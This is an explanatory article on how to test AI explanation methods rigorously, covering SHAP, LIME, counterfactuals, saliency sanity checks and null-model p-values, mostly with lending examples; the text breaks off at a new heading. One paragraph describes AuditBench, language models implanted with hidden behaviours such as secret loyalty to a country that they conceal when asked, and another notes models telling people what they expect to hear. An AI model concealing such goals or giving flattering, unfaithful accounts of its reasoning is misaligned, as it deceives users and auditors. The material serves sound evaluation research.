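# Rigorous testing of AI explanation methods in industry

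## What AI explanation methods do and what is disputed about them

An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of why an AI model gave an output, or of how the model works. Companies use these methods because many of their models, from credit scoring systems to chatbots, are too complicated for anyone to follow directly. Most of the methods are post hoc, meaning that engineers build the model without designing it to be readable and apply the explanation method afterwards.

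Showing that an explanation is accurate takes different evidence from showing that it is useful. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, an explanation tool ranks "missed payments" as the top reason, and the bank copies that into its letter to the applicant. United States law requires such a letter. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, the lender must give the principal reasons for the refusal and accurately describe the features it considered, but need not state how or why a feature counted against the applicant. The tool may be wrong, and something other than missed payments may have moved the score. Even if the tool is right, the letter may be useless because the applicant cannot act on it and it does not help the loan officer make better decisions.

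Lenders can now choose from many such tools. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes a study, conducted with two Stanford professors, that applied tools from seven technology companies and several open-source tools to a range of underwriting models.

### The main families of method

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. For the refused loan, the result is a ranked list, with missed payments first, then debt, then perhaps time in the current job. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of the application, runs each through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting copies more heavily if they resemble the original. The weights in that formula are the explanation. They apply only to this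 application and ones close to it, so a feature that matters a lot for them may matter little across all applicants.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), writes the model's output as a sum:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the model's average prediction, used when nothing is known about the applicant, and each other φ is one feature's share of the difference between that average and the applicant's prediction. Suppose the average predicted risk of default is 10% and this applicant's is 34%. SHAP might assign 17 of the 24 points to missed payments, 9 to debt, and minus 2 to a long time in the same job. To find these shares, SHAP reveals the features one at a time and records how the expected prediction changes. The changes can depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over every possible order. This way of dividing a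 joint result comes from game theory, where the shares are called Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scheme with three properties: the numbers add up to the output, a feature missing from the input gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes to rely on it at least as much as before. The proof doesn't specify how to calculate the model's output when a feature is missing. Most models cannot run with gaps in their input, so tools fill them with averages or samples. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, though features such as income and debt rarely are.

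Gradient methods, which suit neural networks, calculate how much a very slight change in each input value would change the output. For a photograph, the result is a heat map of the pixels, called a saliency map.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. The method searches for a small change that would do this with everything else held constant. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. The explanation does not reveal the model's internal workings, which Wachter and colleagues consider an advantage. People can understand a decision, contest it or plan for a better one without learning about machine learning, and the lender can keep its trade secrets. Since the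 smallest change is often not the easiest to make, they suggest giving people several counterfactuals.

Other methods look for features inside the network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that engineers train to break the first network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A researcher then reads the texts that activate a feature and gives it a label, such as "mentions of debt", which is a guess about what the feature responds to. Concept-based methods, the family that includes SAEs, are now the most common topic in the field. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that 31% were about concept-based methods.

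The last family of methods, self-explanation, needs no separate tool. A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer, including any reasoning it displays before answering. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt these accounts. The model produces the explanation by predicting text, just as it produced the answer, and has no access to a record of that earlier process. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and models tend to tell people what those people expect to hear.

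### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and much later work relies on this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. A third property, usefulness, is how much the explanation improves someone's performance of a stated task. An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack another.

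*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment showing that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Participants saw hard science and mathematics problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, and half of the answers were wrong. One group of 25 also saw the reasoning text that R1 had produced before answering. Another group of 25 saw an argument for the answer that a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. Participants rated V3's argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, against 56.5% for R1's reasoning text, although V3 had played no part in reaching the answer. People who read V3's argument accepted 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% among people who saw no explanation. This difference in acceptance is based on about a hundred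 judgments per group and is too small to rely on, but the difference in ratings is much larger.

Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example of an explanation that is useful but not faithful to how the model works. A system highlights words in a text, which is meant to show what the model relied on. In fact, it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Better decisions by users therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users' opinions cannot establish this either, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

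An explanation can be faithful to the model but practically useless. A counterfactual such as "you would have qualified if you were ten years younger" may describe a loan model perfectly, but the applicant can't act on it. Moshkovitz and colleagues use changes to age or race as their example of this problem.

Recent experiments on image classifiers show that a model can behave well and have sensible-looking explanations that still describe it badly. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), one training method made the classifiers more robust to a misleading shortcut in the images and more attentive to the foreground, but lowered the score for how well explanations matched the models.

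An explanation's usefulness also depends on who is using it. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, points out that a list of important features, computed from a loan application and the model's score, adds no information about the applicant. A perfect reasoner would therefore gain nothing from the list, but a loan officer might if it draws attention to something the officer had overlooked or shows the model weighing a feature in a way the officer knows is wrong, though how much a given officer gains would have to be measured.

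### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim discussed how to measure interpretability. They wrote that most evaluation at the time rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted the alternatives by how closely each approaches real use.

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the cheapest level of evaluation functionally-grounded. A program computes a proxy for the explanation's quality, such as its length, without human participants. For the loan tool, a tester might delete the missed payments from the application and see whether the model's score recovers. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate when experiments with people have already shown that the proxy tracks something people need, when a method is still immature, or when human experiments would be unethical.

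Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might see a loan application with its explanation and predict the model's decision, or say what would have to change for the model to approve the loan. Lay people are easier to find than loan officers and cost less. The main difficulty is judging whether the simplified task keeps the essence of the real one.

Application-grounded evaluation tests the method with its intended users doing their actual work. For example, loan officers would review real files with and without the tool, and the tester would count the errors they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by a human help other people with the same task. This level of evaluation gives the strongest evidence of usefulness but takes the most time and money. It does not by itself establish faithfulness, as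 the example of the punctuation marks shows.

### Critics and defenders

Critics such as Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers developed methods before settling what the methods were for or how to tell whether they worked; 77% of the papers in their count proposed a new method. Hullman describes a recurring cycle in which a technique becomes popular and critics then expose its blind spots, first with saliency maps and feature importance and more recently with work on the internal mechanisms of networks. Suraj Srinivas, in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026), recalls organising a workshop in 2023 to showcase practical applications and receiving surprisingly few. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) had already called for rigour, citing earlier pleas.

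Defenders of explanation methods can point to benefits in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's output showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this problem. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 44.1% said explanation methods had helped significantly and another 32.4% said moderately. The sample is small, people with good experiences may have been more likely to answer, and earlier research had found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they misread. The critics who ran the survey do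 not deny that the tools can be useful, but they object that hardly anyone can say how useful they are, or when.

A subtler defence is that practice usually comes before theory. Engineers made deep learning work long before anyone had a theory of it, and explanation methods might mature the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, since predictions got measurably better each year, and explanation research has no such signal. This is a good answer, but it supports better measurement more directly than it supports giving new methods lower priority.

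### Rudin's case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it is a mistake to rely on post hoc explanations of models for high-stakes decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. A post hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in their case.

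Rudin also argues that an explanation can agree with a model's decisions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. For example, a model might predict reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A second model could reproduce its predictions fairly well using race, but a defendant given an explanation based on that second model would be misinformed about why the score was high. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it claimed that COMPAS, a risk score widely used in US courts, depended on race.

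Rudin proposes using a model simple enough to be its own explanation. For loans, it could be a set of rules, such as refusing applicants who have a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts, or who have at least four bad past accounts. The rule that applies to a refused applicant is the exact reason for the refusal, and the bank can print it in the letter. Rudin considers a counterfactual from a black box a poor substitute because the bank does not know whether a given applicant would find it easier to cut debt or to earn more.

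Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate than black boxes, at least when the data consist of meaningful features in a table, as loan data do. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules using age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. Rudin therefore suggests a law against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that vendors earn money by keeping their models secret.

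The step from "wrong somewhere" to "untrustworthy" is the weakest in the argument. An explanation can leave out most of what a model does and still correctly identify missed payments as the reason it rejected this application. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, and conclude that testers should measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. They also warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking too. For example, researchers once treated a language network's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on this. The warning has less force for a model that consists of three short rules.

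Rudin's proposal also cannot yet be applied to large language models, because nobody knows how to build one that is readable by design, as Moshkovitz and colleagues (including Rudin) point out. In lending, where the proposal fits best, it meets commercial resistance. *Model explainability reexplained* (2025), a white paper from Zest AI, attributes the push for "interpretable" models to "legacy industry participants" and cites the company's own experiment as proof that its explanations are accurate. Zest AI sells machine-learning credit models, so it has a commercial interest in both claims.

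### Why the standard of evidence stays unsettled

Both camps judge explanations by their accuracy, and hardly anyone in the debate argues that looking convincing is enough. Zest AI defends its explanations as accurate, while Rudin criticizes explanations in general as inaccurate. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge self-explanations by whether people can act on them, but they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

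There is no agreed test of whether an AI explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so testers rely on indirect checks. They scramble the model's weights, delete the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, or retrain the model without those inputs. Each check rests on different assumptions, and a method can pass one and fail another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem for this reason. Language models are especially hard to test because they often give the same answer after a tester removes the words that, according to the explanation, decided it. The explanation may have been false, or the model may have fallen back on what it learned in training once those words were gone.

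Different users also need different things from the same tool. The refused applicant wants a reason that is correct in their own case and that they can act on. A bank examiner wants explanations that are stable across thousands of files. An engineer looking for a bug may settle for a quick, rough hint that is right half the time.

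## Stating what an explanation is supposed to show

Because users want different things from explanations, a tester has to start by writing down what a particular explanation is supposed to do. This claim should be falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could show it to be wrong. "SHAP gives insight into the loan model" is not falsifiable because no result would contradict it.

A testable claim about an explanation has six parts: the model behaviour to explain, the person who will use the explanation, the task they will use it for, the alternative it has to beat, the measure of performance, and the result that would count as failure. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) separates what should be explained, to whom, why and by what means. Those distinctions describe a purpose, but an experiment can refute the claim only if the tester also specifies a comparison,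 a measure and a condition for failure.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* strengthens one claim step by step. The first version is that neurons which respond to a particular feature are "the foundation" of how a network functions. Nobody can refute this, because "the foundation" is undefined. The next version predicts that such neurons exist, which is refutable but too easy to satisfy, since a few might turn up by chance. A better version predicts that switching them off will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that switching off neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that the drop will be larger for more selective neurons. It can also be tested against an alternative hypothesis, that the network represents curves as a pattern across many neurons. The alternative is better supported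 if removing that pattern does more damage than removing single neurons.

The same treatment works for "the explanation tool helps users trust the loan model". Moshkovitz and colleagues give "helps trust" as their example of a vague claim. It is also a poor goal, since a tool that made loan officers trust a wrong score would count as a success. Suppose the bank actually wants officers to notice when a score rests on a wrong entry in the file. An invented test could look like this:

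| Part of the claim | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | "the loan model" | The score for a single application |
| Person | "users" | The bank's own loan officers |
| Task | None | Find the wrong entry in files where a tester has planted one that moved the score |
| Comparison | None | The same files and scores, with a list of the entries furthest from the average |
| Measure | "trust" | Share of planted errors found, and share of sound files wrongly flagged |
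| Failure | None | A gain of less than 10 percentage points in errors found, or more sound files flagged |

The comparison list takes almost no work to produce, so an explanation tool that cannot beat it has added little. The 10-point figure is arbitrary here. A real bank would calculate it from the money saved by catching an error and the cost of the officers' extra reading time.

The tester should fix the threshold before seeing any data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, explains that researchers then cannot quietly replace a claim that misses the numerical bar with a weaker one. Several of that project's most useful results were failures to meet a preset bar. One showed that, late in training, estimates from a popular shortcut for measuring the effects of a network's internal components tended to run opposite to the effects measured directly. A preset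 bar can still be too low, so the people who will rely on the tool should have a say in setting it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that researchers should report how uncertain a finding is, as researchers do in clinical trials, and which other accounts of the result the finding rules out. In the loan test, officers might find more errors only because the tool makes them spend longer on each file. The tester could rule this out by giving both groups the same time.

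*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) distinguishes between claims that mathematics can disprove, claims that need benchmark tests, and claims that need user studies. For example, mathematics can disprove the claim that a model's output stays the same under a certain change to the input, but testing whether a person can predict what a model will do on new inputs requires a user study.

### Two checklists

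Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a five-point checklist for papers on explanation methods:

1. The paper should define its goal precisely. Research on counterfactuals does so, because it looks for the smallest feasible change to the input that alters the prediction. Papers that extract "human-understandable concepts" often never say what a concept is.
2. Its claims should be falsifiable. The good examples are critiques whose experiments could have gone the other way. The bad practice is to treat a claim as an axiom or support it with anecdotes, which were the only evidence in one in three papers in a review they cite.
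3. It should test faithfulness in a way that fits the stated goal, ideally with several different tests. A picture that looks right is not a test.
4. It should describe a concrete use, such as helping refused applicants find changes they can feasibly make.
5. It should evaluate the method with people in the intended setting, and not only with synthetic metrics. Where this is impossible, an automated score will do if someone has shown that it tracks how well people perform the task.

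They concede that perhaps no existing paper meets all five points, though other work shows that each can be met separately. They also make an exception to the third point in a footnote, because a user who only needs to know whether to rely on an answer may not need a faithful explanation. A more serious gap is that none of the five points requires a comparison with a simpler method or a threshold for failure.

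Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a more technical list for studies that use SHAP and similar methods. Their argument is that no attribution is free of assumptions, so a ranking of features means little until readers know the assumptions behind it. They illustrate the list with a credit-risk model:

| Item | What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
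| R1 | The model and the output explained | Decision-tree ensemble; one applicant's probability of default |
| R2 | What counts as a feature | 14 columns of credit data |
| R3 | Reference values | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| R4 | What it means for a feature to be missing | Fill it in without regard to the applicant's other features |
| R5 | How the method covers combinations of features | Exact calculation for tree models |
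| R6 | Which mathematical properties hold | Seven, including that the scores add up to the output |
| R7 | Approximation error and randomness | None |
| R8 | Check against a randomised model | Passed |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability scores | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| R10 | Known ways the method can fail here | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the scores understate their joint effect |

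R4 matters most for SHAP. A tool can replace a missing income with any income from the data, or only with incomes typical of people with debts like this applicant's. The two choices are equivalent only when the features are independent, and when features are perfectly correlated, the Shapley values can differ by any factor. Sarpong and Commey conclude that reporting "the Shapley value" of a feature without stating this choice does not fully specify the number.

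The list helps by making an attribution reproducible, but the credit-risk example doesn't specify a user, a task or a passing score. Infidelity measures how badly the feature scores predict the change in output when a tester adds noise to the input. The example doesn't show whether an infidelity of 0.012 is low enough for a letter to an applicant. It also leaves out the stability score that the full wording of R9 requires. Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

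### Choosing the test to fit the use

An engineer who claims that part of a model causes a fault is predicting that changing that part will remove the fault and leave other behaviour alone. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, say that such a claim needs a stable component, predictable effects from changing it, and clear criteria for success. Many current findings do not meet these requirements. In one case the paper cites, researchers used an SAE to find a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

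Lee and colleagues also imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article could be responding to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's sex, which would not. The training data fit both explanations, so the engineer has to test sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs. Wrong hints are still acceptable in debugging, as long as the engineer can easily try the fix and see whether it works.

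A refused applicant has no such opportunity, and the notice may have several purposes. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, list three for notices in the United States: revealing discrimination, exposing errors in the data, and showing the applicant how to get a better result. For the last of these they propose a responsiveness score, which is the share of feasible changes to one feature that would turn the refusal into an approval:

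μⱼ(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = approval | a is a feasible change to feature j)

In a small example, a refused applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always secure approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. For one person refused by a model trained on real credit data, the four features with the highest SHAP scores were each either impossible to change or made no difference when changed. Changing either of two other features, monthly income or having multiple credit lines, could have secured approval.

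This doesn't make the SHAP list unfaithful. A notice that gives age as a reason won't help an applicant get a loan next year, but it could support a discrimination claim. The responsiveness score also treats all feasible changes as equally likely, although doubling an income is harder than closing an account. A lender should therefore test separately whether its stated reasons are accurate and whether they help applicants.

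*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 items for evaluating explanations in hospital tools, starting with the explanation's purpose. Clinicians rate explanations on four-point scales for relevance, coherence and actionability, and the acceptable rating depends on the intended use. For example, a long hospital stay may predict that a patient will deteriorate, but the doctor cannot act on it. Counterfactual explanations may take too long to read in intensive care.

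The coherence item measures plausibility, meaning how well an explanation agrees with expert beliefs. If a model relies on a quirk of the hospital's records, a faithful explanation will score low and a false but medically sensible one will score high. The list has a separate item for correctness, but it requires a known right answer for comparison. Ratings of actionability also cannot replace a count of how many decisions improve.

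In a safety audit, the serious failure is missing a dangerous behaviour, and the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for. The tester therefore needs models whose hidden faults are already known. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the models do not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigates them with different sets of tools, and each tool is scored by how often the agent succeeds. Success varied greatly with the training technique used to implant the behaviour. A claim that a tool "finds hidden behaviours" should therefore state which kinds it finds. The tool may also perform differently on faults that arise by accident.

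### Explanations as a means to a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes valuing every explanation by how much it improves a decision. The tester specifies the possible actions, the unknown facts that matter, a score for each combination of action and fact, and how likely each fact is beforehand. In the paper's medical example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. The score is 1 for a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy patient, and a fixed value ε between 0 and 1 for no biopsy. A biopsy is therefore the better choice whenever the probability of disease exceeds ε.

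They then define three values:

- Theoretic value = R(patient data) − R(prior)
- Human-complementary value = R(patient data) − R(human decisions)
- Behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without)

R is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who has only the information in brackets, where the prior is how common the disease is. B is the average score real people achieve. The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. It measures how much anyone could gain by telling patients apart, and if it is close to zero, the task cannot be used to test whether an explanation method works. On chest X-ray data with ε at 0.5, it was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score available from the prior alone. The human-complementary value is the possible gain beyond what people's unaided decisions capture.

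Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments this way. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and highlighting random words raised it by 7, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The claim that LIME is better than no explanation would have passed, but the claim that it is better than random highlighting would have been hard to support. In the other experiment, on the sentiment of product reviews, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The explanations contained little that people had not already used, so Guo and colleagues say their analysis would have predicted this disappointing result.

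This approach makes failures much easier to interpret, but it requires a score that captures everything that matters in the decision. Readers who commented on Jessica Hullman's article about the work raised cases where the score would fall short. A radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably want to review the machine's reasons even if this doesn't improve accuracy. A loan officer who learns that the model marked down a transgender applicant for lower job security may approve the loan on principle, which the benchmark could count as a worse decision. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the decision problem is wrongly specified. Moshkovitz and colleagues also accept that understanding a model can be a goal in itself. Experiments can't settle the moral question of whether people are owed reasons, but a company that gives reasons can still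 test whether they are true.

### Objections to putting foundations first

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to prioritize definitions and evaluation over new methods, though they don't propose pausing work on new methods. They consider the objection that the field is too young for this, and that if many current methods are broken, researchers should drop them and try others instead of wasting effort building theory around them. They reply that the foundations they want include goals and evaluations for future methods, not just theorems about existing ones. This reply succeeds for testing, because researchers need a test to know which methods to drop. It is less convincing for formal definitions, which could commit the field to the wrong target early. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, for example, makes a model's interpretability an objective mathematical property, but only once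 everyone has accepted the same premises.

Another objection is that quick, unrigorous methods help practitioners now, while foundations could take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that sound principles may eventually bring larger advances and spare researchers dead ends, but they offer little evidence for this prediction. And LIME exposed a classifier's reliance on the word "Posting" without an agreed theory of explanation. A better reply is that a testable claim takes an afternoon to write, which slows nobody down much. It would be unreasonable, though, to demand a full study with loan officers or doctors for every early idea.

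The remaining objection is that theory usually follows practice in deep learning. The reply is that explanation research has no clear signal of progress. That reply is strong against methods that researchers support only with attractive pictures, but weaker where a benchmark has known answers. On *AuditBench*, developers can see whether a new tool finds more of the implanted behaviours and improve it by trial and error before anyone agrees on what an explanation is.

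## Checking explanations against randomised and manipulated models

The easiest way to refute a claim about an explanation method is to run the method on a model that has learned nothing. An engineer copies the loan model, replaces the copy's weights with random numbers, and uses the tool to explain the copy's output for the same application. If the tool ranks missed payments first for many different random copies, its ranking doesn't depend on what the bank's model learned from past loans, and the bank should not put that ranking in a letter. Testers call the random copy a null model, a model known to lack the mechanism that the explanation is supposed to identify.

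### Randomised weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this check well known by applying it to the heat maps that explain image classifiers. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on photographs, one block at a time, starting with the block nearest the output. After 17 steps, none of the trained weights remained. At each step they redrew the heat maps and measured how much the maps had changed. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

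The maps from plain gradients changed substantially, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation failed the test because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. This method discards negative values as it calculates gradients back through the network, which makes the maps crisper. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by the Grad-CAM map, failed too.

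Adebayo and colleagues also randomised the training data. They shuffled the labels on a set of handwritten digits, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On new pictures this network could only guess, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as important. The same failure would be serious in a hospital, because explanations that stay the same after a network is retrained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses cannot explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

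People looking at the pictures would have missed this. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image without using any model. The heat maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. It adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image, usually a black one, to the real image, and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. The outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks, because the multiplication preserves the shape of the image even when the gradients are noise. But randomisation scrambled the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, almost at once. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero.

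### Disputes over the randomisation test

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had been harsher on such methods. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly defended Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients gives each of those pixels a score of zero, whatever the network, so any two maps agree on most of the image. The workshop paper had also ignored the signs of the scores. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between maps fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, which is what random numbers multiplied by the same image would give. When they kept the signs, it fell to 0. They add that none of this shows the method to be trustworthy,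 and they concede that the way tools display the maps needs more work. Someone who sees only an unsigned heat map can still mistake a random network's map for a real one.

The result also depends on the task. A digit on an empty background leaves nothing else to highlight, so even a correct map may look the same for a trained network and a random one. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object from a particular group, here the espresso. Guided Backpropagation passed the test, as did plain gradients, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that even when done carefully, the test may be too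 weak to separate the methods people use in practice.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a "heat map" of pure noise gets a nearly perfect score, because each new map looks unlike the last. The test therefore makes noisy methods look better than they are. They also show why a good map may change only a little when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. They advise against using the test to rank methods, and note that Guided Backpropagation beats plain gradients on a different kind of faithfulness test.

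These objections do not invalidate the logic of the test, and its critics accept that a useful explanation has to depend on the model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified produce different explanations when the weights are randomised. A tester should randomise the whole network, keep the signs, and choose a task where the trained and random models ought to get different explanations. Passing under those conditions is a minimum requirement, and a method that fails is unsuitable for debugging that model.

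### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions, because it tested a very large number of regions without correcting for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and describes a similar test on BERT, an early language model. The experimenters gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and found nominally significant associations between its internal activity and whether the reviews were positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

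A standard statistical correction for the number of comparisons would remove the chance patterns but leave the probe's result, which is real and easy to misread. Film reviews contain words such as "awful", and a random network passes some of that information along. The probe detects this information, and a careless researcher could wrongly report that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

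*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways for an explanation to go wrong:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the random seed, the sample or the settings, or is a lucky hit among many comparisons.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly, as when a straight-line formula has to describe a loan model with sharp cut-offs.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well.
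- **Mismatch between measure and claim.** The researcher measures one thing and reports another, as with the sentiment probe.

Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and null models detect much of the mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the most fundamental of the four problems.

### Calculating a p-value from null models

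The paper turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test:

1. Choose a number that measures how well the explanation fits, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Run the method on the real model and record that number.
3. Build B null models.
4. Run the whole method again on each null model, including any training of probes, and record the number each time.
5. Count the null results that are at least as large as the real one, and calculate

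p = (1 + number of null results at least as large) / (B + 1)

If a tester builds 99 null models and 4 of them score at least as high as the real model, then p = (1 + 4) / (99 + 1) = 0.05. This means that if the real model were no different from the null models, a result this high would occur about 5% of the time. It does not mean that the explanation has a 95% chance of being right. The added 1 counts the real model as one of the draws, so p can never be zero. The smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 null models and about 0.0099 with 100.

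On sentiment, with 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies of BERT, probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The last experiment examined the claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes on Pythia-160m, a small model, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. But the model's word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words before any layer has processed them, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and about 38% could still be predicted after the vectors passed through random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than that, so it had learned something about geography, though much less than a comparison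 with guessing would suggest.

Different null models test different alternatives:

| Null model | What a tester can rule out if the real model does clearly better |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the raw input alone produce the result |
| Original word vectors, all other weights random | The information was already in the word vectors |
| One block of layers random | What that block learned makes no difference |
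| Internal activity rotated at random | Any other directions would have done as well as the ones the method picked |
| Labels shuffled | The method can fit any labels at all |
| Partly trained copy | The structure appears early, before the model has learned the task |

The null model has to suit the claim being tested. Rotating the activity keeps everything a linear probe can read, so the probe would score the same and the test would be uninformative. But the same rotation is a sensible way to test a claim that particular neurons matter.

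The computation required is a poor reason to skip the test, because rotations and shuffled labels need no retraining of the model, and 20 null models are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* emphasises that passing is only a minimum requirement. A small p-value shows that the method found something in the trained model that it does not find in random ones. The explanation could still misdescribe what the method found, or be one of many that fit equally well.

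### Several explanations for one network

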